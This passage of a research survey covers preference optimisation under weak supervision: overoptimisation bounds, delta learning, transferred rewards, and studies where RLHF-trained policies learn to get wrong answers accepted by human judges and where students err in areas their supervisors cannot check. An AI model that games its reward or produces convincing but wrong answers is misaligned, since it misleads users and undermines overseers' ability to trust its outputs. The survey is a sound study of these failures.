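The z term comes from the chi-squared penalty. The researchers keep the logarithm, and with it some KL penalty, because DPO's method of expressing the reward in terms of the policy does not work with chi-squared alone. χPO also clips extreme differences between the two responses.

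Replacing the KL penalty with the mixed penalty makes large increases in a response's probability much harder to achieve. If rewards range over one point and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as before. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

In the earlier example, the reward model overrates one response in a thousand by five points. The mixed penalty cuts the best policy's share of overrated responses from 13% to about 0.45% at a β of 1, and from 96% to about 0.9% at a β of 0.5. But it would hold back a rare response that really was five points better just as firmly.

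DPO's guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy it could have chosen, whereas χPO's guarantee depends only on the policy used for comparison. To come within ε of that policy's reward, χPO needs a number of pairs roughly proportional to κ/ε². It will therefore do almost as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover others badly. The researchers also construct a case in which no value of β gives DPO a comparable result. But the best value of β for χPO depends on quantities that developers don't know, and the number of pairs it needs grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

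χPO cannot supply missing comparisons either. Leaving clipping aside, its loss at a β of 1 is 0.07 for P and 0.20 for Q, so it prefers P. However, a policy with probabilities of about 0.092, 0.008 and 0.900 has the same χPO loss as P and still writes C 90% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the pairs came from the reference, in which case 18% of them would compare C with A or B. Here, none of them do.

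### Choosing from more samples

Best-of-N sampling needs no policy training. A model writes N responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A larger N makes it more likely that the samples include a good response, but also one the reward model overrates. If one response in a thousand is badly overrated, the chance of drawing at least one such response is 1% with ten samples and 63% with a thousand.

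Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put both effects into one bound. Let ε be the reward model's root mean squared error on the reference's responses, κ the average coverage of the policy used for comparison, and let rewards range from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants, best-of-N falls short of that policy by at most

κ × log(1/ε) / N + ε × √N

With κ = 16 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring the logarithm, the bound is lowest, at about 0.22, when the number of samples N is around 220. By N = 10,000 it has risen to 1, which guarantees nothing. The researchers prove that the shortfall does grow with √N in some cases, so the second term reflects a real weakness.

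No method can guarantee a shortfall much below √κ × ε, which is 0.04 in this example. Best-of-N can get close to the equivalent limit when the largest ratio, not just the average, is small. In general it can't, because N has to be both large enough to find good responses and small enough to avoid overrated ones.

The researchers' alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses the N samples to set a threshold, then draws new responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. This approximates a policy with a chi-squared penalty. A setting separate from N controls caution, so extra samples never push performance below a fixed guarantee.

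The researchers tried both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a general-purpose reward model. As N increased, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, even though the scores of the selected answers kept rising. With pessimism, the scores levelled off and accuracy did not decline.

### Overoptimisation from 2022 to 2026

Optimisation shift has a measurable result that researchers call reward overoptimisation, in which the score that training maximises keeps rising while actual quality levels off or falls.

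Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label comparisons, and trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As the responses moved away from the reference policy, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL distance, then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, though the curves had different shapes.

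Larger policies wrote better responses than smaller ones but gained less from optimisation. They overoptimised about as much, and their gold scores peaked at about the same KL distance, so a more capable student is not necessarily safer to optimise against a flawed reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

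*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, released in September 2026, proposes a clean rule for the amount of preference data, which the 2022 study did not find. The gold model has 70 billion parameters and the proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public chat site, sampled 600 responses to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. To test them, they had each proxy pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

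In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL distance from the reference, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards among responses, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the reference helps only until the data run out. Ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of KL distance.

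The best gold score in the experiments closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This rule explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two rules. Under either rule, the gains from more data diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling the data again would raise it by less than 3%.

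In the runs with noisy labels, √(log M) still explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation, though log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy. Under the theory, noise can reduce the gain but not change the rule. Coste and colleagues had earlier found that ensembles of reward models can reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the same.

These results are probably optimistic for someone training a policy. For each proxy, the researchers reported the number of samples that gave the highest gold score, but a developer without a gold model wouldn't know when to stop sampling. OpenAI's early stopping on trusted labels had the same problem. Best-of-8,192 is also fairly mild optimisation, with a KL distance of at most about 8, whereas the DPO policies that wrote Reddit summaries reached KL distances of 45 and 69 from their references. These experiments also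 use a large model to label data for smaller ones, which is the reverse of weak supervision.

### New prompts, new responses and more data

The coverage coefficient compares how often a policy gives a response to a prompt with how often that response appears in the data for the same prompt. The theorems assume that training and deployment have the same mix of prompts, so a low coefficient does not guarantee that the policy will perform well if that mix changes at deployment.

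Multiplying two ratios accounts for changes in both prompts and answers. Suppose questions about dogs make up 1% of the pharmacy assistant's labelled prompts and 20% of customers' questions. Errors on those questions count 20 times as much in deployment as in the labelled data. If the policy also gives certain answers to those questions five times as often as they appear in the data, errors on those answers count 100 times as much.

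Poor coverage of prompts and poor coverage of responses need different remedies. Sampling fresh responses from the current policy covers the answers it now writes, but if every prompt is about human medicine, it adds no data on veterinary questions. Collecting veterinary prompts helps with those questions, but the reward model may still misjudge the style of answer the policy has drifted towards. A KL penalty towards the reference policy can't correct that policy's own mistakes on unfamiliar questions.

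*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) provides some evidence on response coverage alone. It kept a dataset's prompts and used either the original responses or new ones sampled from the model before training. It also varied whether the model first learned to imitate the preferred responses, which made six settings. In several cases, DPO did better with randomly chosen samples from the model than with pairs selected to include the model's best samples. Selecting the best samples may narrow the range of responses too much, but the comparison was designed to find good settings for each algorithm and did not test that explanation.

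Refreshing the responses during training seems to help more generally. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that DPO is sensitive to differences between the model's outputs and the preference data, and that repeated rounds of DPO on new data work better than one round on fixed data. It also notes that an "offline" method becomes effectively online if its data keep being updated. Even with better coverage, DPO still failed to improve performance on hard tasks such as writing code.

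It is harder to say whether variety matters more than quantity. The 2026 scaling experiment used datasets of two to 1,000 prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts rose together. Either could have caused the improvement.

A controlled test would fix the total at, say, 30,000 comparisons and spread them over 100, 1,000 or 30,000 prompts. It would then fix the set of prompts and vary the number of comparisons per prompt. The coverage theory suggests that extra comparisons of the same few responses should help little once the reward model has learned to rank them, but it doesn't predict how many prompts are enough. That depends on how well the model generalises from one prompt to another.

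### Full coverage with wrong labels

In all these guarantees, a reward model's error is its distance from the true reward. The theorems about the number of pairs also assume that labels follow the true preferences, apart from random disagreement. A weak supervisor's consistent mistakes violate that assumption, and collecting more pairs doesn't average them out. The remaining error is multiplied by the coverage coefficient, so a small coefficient limits the damage but doesn't remove it.

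Suppose engineers notice that nobody has judged C and ask the weak supervisor to compare it with A and B. C is the worst response because it confidently gives the wrong dose. The supervisor prefers C to A 98% of the time because of C's confident tone. It correctly prefers A to B 80% of the time.

Every response now has plenty of labels. At a β of 1, the best KL-penalised policy for these preferences is almost exactly Q, which writes C 90% of the time. RLHF and DPO would both move the policy towards Q, and HyPO's extra penalty would only partly limit that shift. With χPO's mixed penalty, the policy would write C about 36% of the time, which is better than 90% but still far more than the reference's 10%.

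Before the new labels, a policy held close to the reference would have written C about 12% of the time, so the extra coverage made the result considerably worse. Sending a policy's latest responses back to the supervisor is therefore a good remedy for optimisation shift only if the supervisor can judge them. The engineers could check this by having a pharmacist compare a few dozen of the new pairs before training on the rest.

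## Training strong policies on the preferences of small models

Most weak-to-strong experiments on preferences end with a reward model, but a smaller number also train a policy and score its outputs. These policies have often done surprisingly well, sometimes as well as policies trained with much better supervision. Some of that success comes from the weak feedback, and some may come from how the researchers scored the outputs.

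### Pairs written by two small models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained policies on preference pairs labelled without a judge. They had a small model and an even smaller one answer each prompt, and always labelled the larger model's response as better. Their hypothesis is that a student can learn from the difference (the "delta") within each pair, even if it could already write a better response than either.

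The weakness here is mostly in the responses, not the labels. On the main dataset, GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels assigned by model size alone.

The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with eight billion parameters that had been trained to follow instructions but not yet on preferences. It averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, and was then trained with DPO on 264,806 preference pairs.

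| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Student's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Standard Tülu 3 data | Many models, some far larger | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets did as well as the standard Tülu 3 data. To make the standard data, the developers had sampled responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them.

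In a pilot study, the researchers removed all responses by stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In another experiment, the same Llama model learned to prefer its own responses to those of a three-billion-parameter model. Its average rose to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small but fit the hypothesis.

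Qwen 3B, one of the small models, scored slightly higher than the student overall and twice as high on MATH, a set of competition problems (63.1 against 31.2), so part of the student's 11-point gain on MATH could be ordinary learning from a better source. Qwen 1.5B provides cleaner evidence of weak-to-strong generalisation because it was weaker than the student on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 66.2, while the student began at 76.0 and reached 79.8 after training on pairs with Qwen 1.5B's responses as the preferred ones. The student had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o responses before the experiment began, so only the preference stage lacked strong supervision.

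### Which differences help

To find out what makes a preference pair useful, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Students improved more as the average rating gap widened to about 0.55, but wider gaps brought no further benefit. The quality of the preferred response mattered little once the model that wrote it was about as strong as the student.

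Two datasets made the student worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected responses came from models with 32 and 14 billion. During training, DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Since these were all much better than what the student usually wrote, the researchers suspect that the student was unlearning good behaviour.

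Learning from a difference between responses also sets no limit on how far the model shifts. In a toy experiment, a three-billion-parameter Llama model initially put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in each answer. After it was trained to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, its answers had 81.1 headings on average, and in some of them nearly every word was a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading responses alone instead reduced the average to 4.4. The comparisons always favoured more headings and included no examples with too many. Optimisation shift arises from this kind of gap in coverage, and here it occurred under DPO on a fixed dataset.

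### Why two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. Each model is a direction in d-dimensional space and outputs "yes" for any input that has a positive dot product with that direction. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. An angle of 36 degrees gives 80% accuracy, and a right angle gives 50%.

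Training raises the probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers the probability of the worse teacher's answer. When the teachers agree, these effects cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, the student moves in the direction

(better teacher's direction) − (worse teacher's direction)

with both directions scaled to length one. Let α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the better and worse teachers make with the truth. The difference then has a component of α_c − α_r along the true direction, which is positive however poor both teachers are. Errors that the teachers share disappear in the subtraction.

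Errors that they don't share remain, and these do harm if they reinforce the student's own. With α₀ as the student's cosine, training can improve the student if

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the teachers' remaining errors point the same way as the student's. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the overlap is usually tiny. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would help once d exceeds 2,000.

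The guaranteed improvement can be very small, though. If the errors of all three models in that example are unrelated, this training raises the student's accuracy from 80% to at most about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student's accuracy falls to about 57%, below that of either teacher. The theorem explains how training on the difference between the teachers can improve the student, but not why language models gained several points. Real models also learn from much the same text, so their errors are probably related.

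The model whose responses are preferred can also be the worse one on some measures, which may help explain why students became less safe. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into unsafe answers), Qwen 3B averaged 57.6 and the smaller Qwen 1.5B averaged 71.1. The student trained to prefer Qwen 3B's responses fell from 90.1 to 74.7. But this can't fully explain the decline, because Llama 3B resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, and the student trained on that pair still fell to 82.0. The standard Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the prompts, which all these datasets share and which may not bring out useful differences in safety.

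### Reading a reward from a small model's training

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, take the reward implied by a small model's DPO training and use it to train a large model. The large model learns from single responses, with the loss

( γ log(π(y)/ref(y)) − log(π_w(y)/ref_w(y)) )² / length of y

Here π is the large model during this training, and ref is the large model before it. The small model is π_w after its own training and ref_w before it. Length is the number of tokens in the response.

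With γ at 1, the large model should change each response's probability by the same factor as the small model did. A lower γ means larger changes. Suppose preference training made the small model 1.2 times as likely to write some response. With γ at 0.1, the value in the main experiments, the large model should become 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely to write it. This corresponds to a KL penalty one tenth as strong as the small model's.

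In their derivation, Zhu and colleagues treat the constant for each prompt as negligible, even though it doesn't cancel here as it does in DPO's loss.

The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on UltraFeedback, then transferred the resulting changes to a 7-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o mini compared the answers with those of older GPT-4 models on the first two benchmarks and graded them out of ten on the third.

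| | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, before training | 2.4% | 5.3% | 5.05 |
| Small model, after DPO | 4.0% | 8.9% | 5.60 |
| Large model, before training | 39.7% | 30.7% | 7.19 |
| Large model, after DPO | 39.3% | 32.1% | 7.26 |
| Large model, with the small model's reward | 49.6% | 47.0% | 7.33 |

Training the large model with DPO on the same dataset barely changed it, but training it with the small model's reward improved it considerably. A second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, gave similar Arena-Hard results.

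The small model's contribution is less clear. DPO had not improved a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, yet the changes it made to that model still raised the large model to 45.0% on Arena-Hard. In a Llama version of the experiment, the small model's Arena-Hard score fell from 12.6% to 11.2% after DPO, while the large model that learned from its changes rose from 48.3% to 57.2%. The large model's improvement therefore doesn't depend on any measured improvement in the small one.

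Some of the gain probably comes from the low γ. To test this, Zhu and colleagues amplified the seven-billion-parameter base model's own DPO changes, without using a small model. With Qwen2.5-72B as judge, DPO had raised the model's score from 4.7% to 11.2%, and amplification raised it to 15.3%. The small model's reward raised it to 27.7%, so amplification alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain it.

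### A labeller with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, come closest to the usual weak-to-strong setup of supervisor, student and ceiling. They used DPO to train the supervisor, the 125-million-parameter language model OPT-125M, on human labels for part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The supervisor then labelled the remaining pairs using its implicit DPO reward. They trained OPT students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on these labels with DPO, and trained the ceiling models on human labels for the same pairs.

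The supervisor agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, but its students matched or slightly beat the ceiling models when scored by a gold reward model. The performance gap recovered (PGR) would be about 100% or higher, compared with roughly 10% for OpenAI's reward models. Llama, Mistral and Gemma students, and those in a separate experiment on Reddit summaries, also did at least as well with weak labels as with human labels.

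Tao and Li argue, with some evidence, that agreement with noisy human labels is a poor measure of feedback. When the supervisor disagreed with the human label, the gold model agreed with the supervisor 44.3% of the time. Many of these pairs were near-ties. When GPT-4 compared each pair in a sample ten times, it made its more frequent choice 66% of the time on average, against 84% for pairs where the human and the supervisor agreed. Errors on near-ties should do a policy little harm, because either response is acceptable.

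But the results may also mean that this experiment was insensitive to label quality. Students trained on labels from OPT-125M did about as well as students trained on labels from a model ten times its size, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model or GPT-4. A student trained only on pairs where the weak label contradicted the human one still scored 1.79 higher in gold reward than the untrained model. A student trained on all the weak labels scored 2.61 higher.

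This is probably partly because every student first learned to imitate the responses labelled as preferred. Nearly all of these are recognisable attempts to answer the question, so a base model learns a lot about being an assistant by imitating them, even if the labels are wrong. The untrained model is therefore a poor baseline for measuring what the labels contribute.

GPT-4 also compared the weakly supervised students directly with the ceiling models, and the win rates were close to 50%. With 100 prompts per comparison, the standard error is about five points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The supervisor's training pairs, the students' training pairs and the test prompts all came from the same dataset, so the experiment provides no evidence about distribution shift.

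### From Reddit posts to news articles

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama and OLMo base models, with eight and seven billion parameters respectively, in one domain and tested them in another. One experiment trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. Another went from questions about engineering to questions about cooking, and a third from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence. None of the supervisors was weaker than its student, so the experiments isolate the effect of changing the domain.

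The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred the Llama policy's summary to a human-written one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt.

| Training | Reddit win rate | News win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Imitation of Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
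| The same, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| The same, then PPO on Reddit preferences | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| The same, then GRPO on Reddit preferences | 62.6% | 58.8% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods like DPO, which learn from fixed pairs, specialise too much in the original domain, because the gap between the two domains is 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO. The win rates on news suggest a different reading. All three methods scored between 58% and 60%, so DPO was about as good as the others on news and much better on Reddit. Preference training on Reddit had also improved the news summaries by more than 20 points. A wide gap can come from unusually good results in the original domain, so its size matters little to a developer choosing a policy for news.

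The OLMo results show the same problem with relying on the gap. The untrained model had a gap of only 2.6 points but won 39.1% of comparisons on news. After imitating summaries from both domains and then training with DPO on Reddit preferences, it had a gap of 20.9 points and won 66.9%.

Safety transferred much less well. After GRPO with a reward model trained to pick the safer of two answers about cybercrime, only 39.5% of the Llama policy's responses to prompts about violence passed OpenAI's moderation filter, compared with 32.9% for the base model.

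### Generated labels and their cost in diversity

Developers who lack preference labels for a new domain can have a model generate them. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than the students, write new responses to prompts from the target domain, and labelled each one as better than the original response in the dataset. On the violence prompts, this method raised the share of safe responses after GRPO from 39.5% to 95.6%. But the moderation filter only detects unsafe content, so a policy could also score well by refusing harmless requests.

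Generated pairs also produced the best news summaries.

| Generated training data | Reddit win rate | News win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, imitation only | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Reddit, with DPO | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| News, imitation only | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| News, with DPO | 95.8% | 78.5% |

The researchers attribute most of the benefit to matching the target domain, since the same teacher wrote both the news and Reddit sets and the news data worked much better on news. But the news data also worked better on Reddit, where policies trained on the generated Reddit summaries should have done best if matching the domain were the main cause. Something else about the news data must have helped, and it wasn't simply the amount of data, because a tenth of it gave nearly the same results in both domains.

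The higher win rates came with much less variety in the summaries. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each text and scored how much their meanings differed, with higher scores meaning more variety. The Llama policy scored 0.46 after imitating Reddit summaries and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences. Methods that learned from fixed sets of generated news data scored only 0.07 or 0.08. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, at 0.22 and 0.25, perhaps because they learn from their own varied responses.

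The policy's summaries of any one article varied less, which may be harmless, or even useful if it means fewer contradictions. Its summaries of different articles also sounded alike. Those of articles on food trends, a Greek island and football refereeing all began with "The article discusses" and continued in much the same way. After training on generated news pairs, the policy used this template in about 10% of its summaries, close to the teacher's 10.5%, while only about 0.2% of human summaries used it. The policy had copied a habit of its teacher's that is unrelated to news. A weak supervisor that writes responses could pass on its habits in the same way.

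### What the AI judges reward

GPT-5-nano did not penalise this template and may have favoured it. In a check of 200 generated pairs for each of the summary and cooking tasks, it preferred the teacher's response to the original in about 97% of cases. The same model later judged the students' responses against human-written ones, so a student could win most comparisons by imitating the teacher, whether GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's responses for their accuracy or their style.

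The results of the cooking experiment depended on the judge's instructions. Policies trained on engineering questions seemed to lose almost no performance when they answered questions about food. But they often answered like engineers, for instance by explaining the vegetables under a roast turkey in terms of fat, smoke and fire risk. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers that didn't suit a cooking forum, the win rate of the engineering-trained DPO policy fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, and that of the policy trained on generated cooking pairs rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

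Karouzos and colleagues also compared the judge with people on 60 pairs of answers from each of the two forums. The judge agreed with individual annotators 62 to 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, which is reasonable evidence that it reflects ordinary readers' opinions. But the annotators needed no expertise in engineering or cooking, so the comparison can't show whether the judge would notice a confidently stated mistake that only an expert would catch.

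The large Qwen model that learned from a small model's reward raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 20.0 points, but by only 16.3 after correction for length. Longer answers may therefore explain some of the gain, though far from all of it. The model's average on five tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by only about one point, all of it from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The training seems mainly to have changed how the model presents its answers. This could be a real improvement for users, but an AI judge might overvalue it.

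The evidence for delta learning depends less on AI judges. Of its 11 benchmarks, only AlpacaEval 2 uses one, and the student's score there rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Without that benchmark, the student's average gain falls from 6.2 points to 4.4, but training on the pairs from small models still gives the same average score as training on the standard Tülu 3 data, 66.1. Geng and colleagues therefore have the strongest evidence in this group that a policy can improve by training on weak data, although they labelled the pairs by which model was larger, not by a weak judge's opinion.

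None of these experiments combines weak labels with a controlled change of domain. Tao and Li used one dataset at a time, and Karouzos and colleagues used human labels or a stronger teacher. The supervisors in RAVEN's preference experiments did label unfamiliar data, but the policies were tested on the kind of data they had trained on. It is therefore unknown whether weak labels harm policies on new data as little as they harmed Le and colleagues' reward models. A direct test would be to train two copies of a policy on the same pairs, one with weak labels and one with trusted labels, and have experts compare their answers in a new domain without knowing which policy wrote which.

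## Systematic errors that training passes on or exploits

A supervisor's consistent mistakes can harm a policy in two ways. The student may learn the mistakes, such as a preference for longer responses. Optimisation may also move the policy towards responses that the supervisor misjudges, even if such responses were rare in the labelled data. Researchers have looked for both effects, using human judges and small models.

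### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that a model wrote before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which version wrote each answer.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. A judge who could read the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The judge had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could run it on test cases.

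The 35 judges of the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Each task used 250 questions, and the judging took 150 hours in all.

The researchers used PPO to train policies with seven billion parameters. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's ratings of similar answers and arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' responses. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between judges.

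| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judges' overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The policies' true accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

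The rates for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The sampling scheme implies roughly 100 such questions per setting, which would make the standard error of the difference about seven points. Even the smallest rise, 18.3 points, is well above that. Most individual judges also got worse, though they spent at least as long on the trained model's answers. The programming result is less certain when analysed by judge (p = 0.049), because there were only ten judges.

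As a check, the researchers trained policies on true correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The imperfect reward therefore seems to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The comparison is cleaner for programs than for reading, where the new reward depended only on the chosen answer. The arguments in the reading task remained unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure.

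The policies had learned to produce responses that received higher rewards than they deserved, as in reward overoptimisation, and these judges, who had not supplied the training rewards, overrated them too. Developers therefore can't measure a judge's accuracy once, before training, and then rely on it, because judges like these would make more mistakes comparing the trained policy's responses than they did on the old ones.

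### Help for human judges

Giving raters more time may not be enough to prevent these errors. The task-specific reward was based on ratings from people with no time limit, yet acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 points, about as much as with the general reward.

Better information might matter more. Wen and colleagues list the question, the options, the answer and the argument as inputs to the task-specific reward model, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the reward model could not check an argument against the passage, so it had little to score except plausibility.

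Discarding the verdicts that judges say they are unsure of would miss many of the errors, because judges on the reading task accepted more wrong answers with full confidence after the policy was trained. The researchers also tried a probe on the policies' activations, but it did little better than chance. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

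Another possibility is to give judges an AI assistant that divides up the task, writes test cases or criticises the answer. Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them, has had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

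Those experiments used questions with a correct answer. Debate helps less when two responses differ mainly in tone or length, since each side may be right for some readers. Wen and colleagues test none of these aids, and they also point out that most studies of assisted judging don't test it on subtle, misleading errors. A useful experiment would train one policy on assisted judgements and another on unassisted ones, then compare how many wrong answers the judges accept from each.

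### Which correct judgements a student loses

When the supervisor is a small model, researchers can test its knowledge of each pair. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used this in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* to study students that learn harmlessness from a weak supervisor while also training towards a conflicting goal. They asked which harmlessness judgements the conflicting goal causes the student to get wrong.

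They used 4,000 pairs from CAI-Harmless for each of trusted training, weak labelling and testing. A model counted as knowing the answer to a test pair if, after training on trusted labels, it gave the better response a probability of at least 0.75. For the student, they applied this test to the strong ceiling. They then sorted the test pairs into four groups by whether the supervisor and the ceiling each knew the answer.

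The researchers then trained a reference student on the weak harmlessness labels alone, and other students with a conflict added:

- In the implicit conflict, the student also learns from trusted comparisons about helpfulness.
- In the explicit conflict, an extra term in the loss rewards the student for choosing the harmful response in pairs where it already does so.

The "conflict tax" is the set of test pairs that the reference student ranks correctly and the conflicted student ranks wrongly. The "deception score" is the share of these losses on pairs where the ceiling knows the answer and the supervisor doesn't. Here is an invented example with 200 losses:

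| | Supervisor knows | Supervisor doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling knows | 30 | 80 |
| Ceiling doesn't know | 10 | 80 |

The score is 80/200, or 0.40. It measures the share of lost pairs that are in the top-right group, so it doesn't depend on how many pairs were lost in total. It would also be 0.40 if only five pairs had been lost to the conflict, two of them in that group.

### Larger gaps and intermediate models

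The researchers used four sizes of GPT-2 and two larger OPT models as reward models. All scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. Scores rose with the student's capability and fell with the supervisor's.

Policies trained with DPO or with SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference model, showed the same pattern. They included a Mistral model with seven billion parameters. Experiments with Llama models of the same size but different ability suggested that capability matters more than the number of parameters. All these results come from single runs.

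Part of the rise would occur even if the losses were random, because a more capable ceiling model ranks more pairs correctly, so more of the losses would fall on pairs that only it ranks correctly. Yang and colleagues checked this with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor and found that the score grew faster than those pairs' share of the test set, so random losses alone do not explain the rise. But pairs that the reference student only just ranks correctly are the easiest to lose, and they may be unusually common among the pairs that only the ceiling model ranks correctly.

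In these experiments, most reward-model students beat their supervisors on harmlessness, but policies trained with SimPO didn't do so consistently, even with better supervisors. Policies trained by the two smallest supervisors ranked the test pairs less accurately than those supervisors did. The result comes from one dataset and measures how well policies rank responses, not how well they write them, but it suggests that success with a reward model may not carry over to a policy.

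Bootstrapping through an intermediate model made the Mistral student rank responses more accurately. It also lowered the student's deception score with every intermediate model the researchers tried, though the score stayed well above zero. They think the intermediate model could answer some of the questions that the original supervisor couldn't. OpenAI had found no such benefit for reward models, so the benefit may depend on the training method.

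Two other remedies did little. The researchers kept only pairs that the supervisor ranked correctly with a confidence of at least 0.75, but the scores did not fall. Identifying such pairs in practice would require trusted labels. In the reward-model experiments, giving less weight to labels the supervisor was unsure about also had a limited effect.

### Whether "deception" is the right word

Deception ordinarily means causing someone to hold a false belief, usually for some purpose. Yang and colleagues suggest that strong students may perceive what their supervisors don't know and make their mistakes in those areas. But in these experiments the supervisor labels the training pairs once and never examines the student's answers, so it has no belief about the student that could be false. The training loss also doesn't reward the student for hiding errors.

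A simpler explanation is that weak labels constrain the student's judgement less where the supervisor is unsure. Suppose the helpfulness data push the student's probability for the harmless response from 0.55 down to 0.45, which turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. If the supervisor's label is 0.95, this shift adds 0.18 to the imitation loss, so training penalises it. If the label is 0.5, the shift adds nothing. Hard labels that are right on only half of similar pairs have much the same effect on average.

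This would also explain why filtering failed. Removing the pairs the supervisor is unsure about leaves no harmlessness labels in that region, so nothing there counteracts the helpfulness data.

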